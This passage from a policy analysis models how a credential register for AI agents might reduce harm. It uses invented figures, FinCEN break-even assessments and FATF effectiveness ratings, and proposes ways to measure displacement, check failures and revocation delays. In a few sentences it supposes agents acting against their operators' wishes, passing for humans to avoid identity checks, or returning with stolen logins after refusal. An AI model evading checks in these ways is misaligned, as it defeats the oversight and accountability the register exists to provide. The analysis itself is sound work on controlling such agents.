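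Suppose criminals plan 1,000 harmful acts, such as false refund claims, and 600 of them meet a gatekeeper who must check credentials. In 420 of those cases the criminal has a rented, stolen or forged credential that passes, and revocation or fear of tracing prevents 42 of the acts. The gatekeepers refuse the other 180, but half of those refused do the same damage elsewhere, so the refusals prevent 90. The rule therefore prevents 132 of the 1,000 acts, or 13.2%.

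| Kind of harm | Share of all harm | b | e | d | t | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless operators | 50% | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.8% |
| Criminals | 40% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 13.2% |
| Agents acting against their operator's wishes | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.0% |
| All harm | 100% | | | | | 15.7% |

For careless operators, e is high on the assumption that nearly all of them register. For agents acting against their operator's wishes, b is low to allow for break-ins, and d is high on the assumption that an agent refused by one gatekeeper will try another way.

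The total is about 16%. Roughly two-thirds of that comes from agents that pass the check, either because someone later stops them or because their operators take more care. The rest comes from refusals.

If checking is optional, b becomes the share of harmful acts that meet a gatekeeper who chooses to check. With b at 0.05 for all three kinds of harm, the total falls to about 1.4%. An optional rule could do better where gatekeepers have their own reasons to check, as Gmail did with bulk email.

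To raise b, Arbel and colleagues would require agents to have valid credentials for economically significant actions, and a business that failed to check those credentials might share liability for the damage. But people shopping for themselves would face no new identity checks, so an agent that passed for a human would avoid them too. Criminals have the most to gain from building such an agent, so even with a strict duty, b is probably lower for criminals than for careless operators.

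### When a stricter check doesn't help

For criminals, the inputs for how many have a passing credential (e) and how many go elsewhere when refused (d) are especially uncertain. The table below varies both and keeps everything else unchanged. Each entry is the share of all harm that is prevented.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.4 (strict check) | 24.3% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
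| e = 0.7 | 18.6% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
| e = 0.9 (lax check) | 14.7% | 13.8% | 12.8% |

In the right-hand column, the strictness of the check makes no difference. If nine out of ten refused criminals go elsewhere, refusing them prevents a tenth of their harm, the same share as letting them in and relying on revocation and tracing. In general, a stricter check reduces harm only if 1 − d, the share of harm prevented by refusal, is greater than t, the share prevented by revocation and tracing.

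For agents acting against their operator's wishes, 1 − d is 0.2 and t is 0.3, so refusing more of them would slightly increase the harm. Both numbers are guesses, so the difference between them is a poor basis for policy. But refusals could still increase harm, because an agent that a website turns away might come back with a stolen login, and then nobody could trace it to its operator.

The result is also sensitive to t for careless operators. If revocation and fear of tracing avert only 10% of their harm instead of 30%, the total averted drops from 16% to 10%. If they avert 50%, it rises to 21%. A government with a limited budget might therefore avert more harm by paying people to answer complaints at night than by buying a better passport scanner.

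The model leaves out several things that would change these numbers. It treats displaced harm as equal to the harm it replaces, although a criminal's second choice is presumably less profitable. It does not count thefts from the register itself. It also holds the inputs fixed, but e would probably rise for criminals once people started renting out registered identities.

### How much a rule has to prevent

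Whether a 16% reduction in harm is worthwhile depends on the cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents cause $2 billion of harm a year. Verifying five million operators a year for the register at $15 each, about what the banks in GAO's sample spent on a new customer, costs $75 million. Gatekeepers spend another $75 million checking credentials, and honest people lose $50 million because their agents are refused. The total is $200 million, so the rule breaks even if it prevents 10% of the harm.

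If the rule reduced harm by 15.7%, it would prevent about $314 million of it, and every entry in the table above exceeds the 10% needed to break even. But if agents cause only $1 billion of harm, the break-even point doubles to 20%, and only the top left entry exceeds it. The benefit depends as much on the amount of harm as on how well the rule works, and nobody has a good estimate of the amount of harm.

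An optional scheme should cost less. If it relied on self-declaration and cost $40 million, its cost would still exceed its benefit of $28 million (1.4% of $2 billion).

The same test works for each extra requirement. In the model, a stricter check that cut e for criminals from 0.7 to 0.4 would prevent another 2.9% of harm, worth about $58 million. The check would be worth adding if it cost less than that, including the losses from driving away honest people. If d were 0.9, the check would be worth nothing.

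FinCEN (2015) applied this test in a preliminary assessment of a rule that would make banks identify the people behind corporate customers, meaning anyone with a stake of at least 25% and one person in control. FinCEN decided that it couldn't estimate the benefits reliably, so it calculated how much the rule would have to reduce crime proceeds to pay for itself. The reduction needed was 0.57% of illicit proceeds in the United States in each of ten years, or about $1.4 billion in the first year.

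FinCEN was deliberately pessimistic about costs. It could quantify only $700 million to $1.5 billion over the ten years, mostly for staff and customers' time, but added $10 billion for computer upgrades, which it called implausibly high. Without the $10 billion, the same calculation gives a break-even point below 0.1%. FinCEN also left out some benefits, such as sparing fraud victims time and distress. It concluded that the rule would "easily" achieve the reduction needed to break even.

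The American Bankers Association objected that FinCEN's assumptions about the benefits were unsubstantiated and overly optimistic, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Challenges Cost-Benefit Analysis of Customer Due Diligence Proposal* (2016). Banks predictably objected to a rule they had to pay for, but they had a point. A break-even calculation shows how much a rule has to achieve without providing evidence that it will.

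The comments improved the cost estimates. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2016) reports that FinCEN first estimated a firm would need one hour to develop and maintain its procedures, then raised the estimate to 56 hours. The final rule had an estimated cost of $148 million to $287 million a year and a break-even point of 0.6%. Anyone proposing a register of agents should expect their first cost estimate to be wrong too, and publish it early enough for small providers to correct it.

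A more serious problem is that nobody could check whether the rule had reached its break-even point. FinCEN started from a Treasury estimate of $300 billion in illicit proceeds a year. Estimates of this kind can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so a fall of 0.6% would be undetectable. A lower break-even point makes it easier to believe that a rule reaches it, but harder to check. By contrast, a marketplace could measure a 10% fall in its false refund claims.

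### How FATF grades countries

The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, an alliance of public authorities, banks and charities, admitted at its October 2026 summit that the preventive effect of anti-money-laundering spending "goes unmeasured" (*Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age*, 2026). Yet FATF has graded countries for decades, and since 2013 it has graded them on effectiveness as well as on their laws.

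FATF gives each country a technical rating on each of its 40 Recommendations, based on whether the country's laws and institutions meet the standard. It also rates the country's effectiveness, from low to high, on 11 "immediate outcomes". RUSI's *I Know it When I See it* explains that these outcomes support three broader goals, including detecting and disrupting threats and keeping criminal money out of the financial system.

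Countries were rated much higher for adopting the rules than for applying them effectively. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries it had assessed for effectiveness, 97% were rated low or moderate at getting private firms to prevent laundering. About half had adequate laws on who owns companies, but only 9% were substantially effective at applying them. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

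Adding the second set of ratings was an improvement, because the first set alone would have made the problem look more than three-quarters solved. But Ronald Pol, whose low estimate of the interdiction rate is often quoted by critics, argues in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that FATF puts the label "outcome" on outputs and activities. An output is something the authorities produce, such as an investigation, and an outcome is a change in the world, such as less fraud. One of the 11 ratings in the second set covers investigating and prosecuting money laundering and another covers international cooperation, but none measures how much crime there is.

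This seems right, and it fits Fracassi and colleagues' finding that evaluations improved compliance without a measurable change in crime. A country could earn better ratings for years without its citizens losing any less money to fraud. A later paper, *Anti-money laundering ratings* (Pol, 2019), found that the official ratings offer "surprisingly little policy-relevant information".

People also misread the ratings. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) converts them into percentages and describes average effectiveness as falling from 30% in 2021 to 28% in 2024. But the number of countries with ratings grew from 115 to 178 over that time, and FATF's follow-up reports don't reassess effectiveness. The average fell because the 63 new countries scored lower, at around 24% on average, so the drop isn't evidence that any country got worse.

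The average for confiscating criminal money, 27%, could also be mistaken for the share of the money that authorities take, which Europol estimated at about 1%. The institute also notes that critics complain that many highly rated countries are popular places to hide and spend dirty money. That could mean that the ratings are wrong, or just that launderers prefer stable banks, as other customers do.

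eucrim's *Moneyval Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* reports that Latvia was rated highly effective at asset recovery, having seized more than €3 billion and confiscated over €300 million. These results are much better evidence than a new law would be, but measuring their effect on crime would also require knowing how much criminal money passed through Latvia before and after.

### The American register's two grades

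A technical rating can be out of date within a year. In 2024, when the American register of company owners opened, FATF raised the United States from "non compliant" to "largely compliant" on its Recommendation about company ownership (FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024)). A year later FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners to the register.

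FATF sent assessors to the United States in March 2026 and published their report on 1 December. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), the country rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes but low on transparency about who owns companies, as it had in 2016. Its technical rating for ownership transparency fell back to "partially compliant". The assessors compared the 32 million companies that the register was meant to cover with the estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year that now have to report.

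The technical rating rose and fell as the text of the rule changed. The effectiveness rating was low both before and after the register, which seems more accurate. But FATF published nothing on effectiveness in this area for the ten years in between, so it would have missed any improvement while the register was running. A government needs more frequent measurements to decide whether to keep a rule.

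The US Treasury announced the evaluation with a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system. The headline was defensible, since nine of the 11 ratings were good, and any agency would have done the same. A law on AI agents should therefore assign the evaluation to someone other than the authority that runs the register, and require that authority to publish the underlying numbers along with any grade.

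### Counting harm instead of entries

The number of registered agents mostly reflects how popular agents are. A better measure for a marketplace is false refund claims per 10,000 orders, or money lost to fraud per $1 million of sales. Either measure should include fraud by humans as well as by agents. Otherwise, if the rule led fraudsters to disguise their agents as people, the marketplace would report a fall in agent fraud while losing just as much money.

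Even a fall in the rate of false claims may not mean that a rule worked. Suppose agents place a million orders in the year before the rule and three million in the year after, while false claims double from 1,000 to 2,000. The rate falls from 10 per 10,000 orders to 6.7. The rule may have held fraud down, or honest people may have started using agents faster than fraudsters did. To tell which happened, evaluators would need to compare these figures with those from places where the rule didn't apply.

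Introducing the rule in different places at different times, in random order, would give the cleanest comparison. If fraud falls at the marketplaces that start first but not at those still waiting, the rule is a likely cause. Estonia's plan to start with individuals isn't random, but it would at least leave companies as a comparison group.

Displacement can badly distort this comparison, because an agent can move to another marketplace in a second. Suppose two groups of marketplaces each get 1,000 false claims a month, and the rule starts in one group. It stops 100 claims and pushes 300 to the other group, leaving 600 in the first and 1,300 in the second. A researcher who compared the groups would find 700 fewer claims where the rule applied, but the rule prevented only 100, since the total fell from 2,000 to 1,900.

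In the same figures, 300 of the 400 claims that left the first group turned up in the second, so the displacement rate, d, is 0.75. To calculate d, the evaluators need data from shops the rule doesn't cover, and they have to start collecting it before the rule begins. They could also compare the total with that of a market the fraudsters can't easily reach, such as one in another language.

### Testing the check and the gatekeepers

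Covert applications directly measure how often the check fails. If inspectors apply with 300 false identities and the register accepts 75, the measured failure rate is 25%, and the true rate is probably between 20% and 30%. If the measured rate fell to 15% in the next year's tests, the check would almost certainly have improved. A fall to 20% could be due to chance, and inspectors would need about 1,100 applications each year to detect a fall that small reliably.

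The failure rate differs from e in the model because criminals can try again. If each false application has a 25% chance of passing and nobody links the applications, someone who applies eight times has a 90% chance of getting at least one credential. So the inspectors should also apply repeatedly with small changes and see whether anyone notices. They should try different methods, including a forged document, a nominee and an employee who controls nothing, since a criminal will use whichever works best. They should also complete the process, unlike the researchers who emailed shell-company firms and stopped at an offer.

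Gatekeepers need separate tests, using orders with missing credentials as well as orders with revoked ones. The share of these test orders that go through would show how often gatekeepers that must check credentials actually do, and b depends heavily on how often they check.

A high number of refusals can look like success even when most of the people refused are honest. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 1,000 of them are dishonest. A check that catches 75% of the dishonest applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones will refuse 750 dishonest people and 1,980 honest ones. Almost three-quarters of those refused are honest. The authority should have someone re-examine a random sample of refusals, and ask people who gave up halfway why they did. It should also publish the results separately for individuals, small projects and large companies, because the overall pass rate could be high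 even if few hobbyists pass.

**Time to revocation** should be measured from when the harm begins, rather than from the first complaint, until services refuse the credential. The median can hide long delays. If nine faulty agents are each stopped after ten minutes and a tenth runs for 30 hours, the median is ten minutes but the average is more than three hours. If all ten do damage at the same rate, the tenth causes about 95% of it. The authority would prefer to report the median, so the law should require it to publish the slowest cases as well.

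### Deciding in advance when to stop

These measurements matter only if a bad result has consequences. Legislators could make the rule expire after, for example, five years, with an independent evaluation due after four. They should also define success in writing beforehand. In the invented example above, success would be a 10% fall in total harm, including harm at shops the rule doesn't cover.

An expiry date may lead companies to put off spending on a system that could disappear. If many gatekeepers wait, their delay will cause the rule to fail its evaluation. Requiring gatekeepers to start checking by a firm date, well before the evaluation, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

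Legislators also have to decide what happens if the evaluation is inconclusive, which seems the most likely result, judging by three decades of bank rules. If the rule has an expiry date, it ends unless they renew it; otherwise it continues by default. Continuing might be reasonable for a cheap rule that covers a few risky acts, but a register that holds the names of millions of private individuals should continue only if there is evidence that it works.

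Evaluators need the records to do any of this, but the people in the register will want their names deleted once it closes. According to Pycraft, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before it exempted them, and it has asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the reports. Many who commented on the exemption wanted them deleted to protect privacy and security. Once the reports are gone, nobody will be able to check how many named a nominee, or whether companies that reported turned up less often in fraud cases. A law on agents could require the authority to let independent researchers make these checks, and to publish the totals, before it deletes the names.
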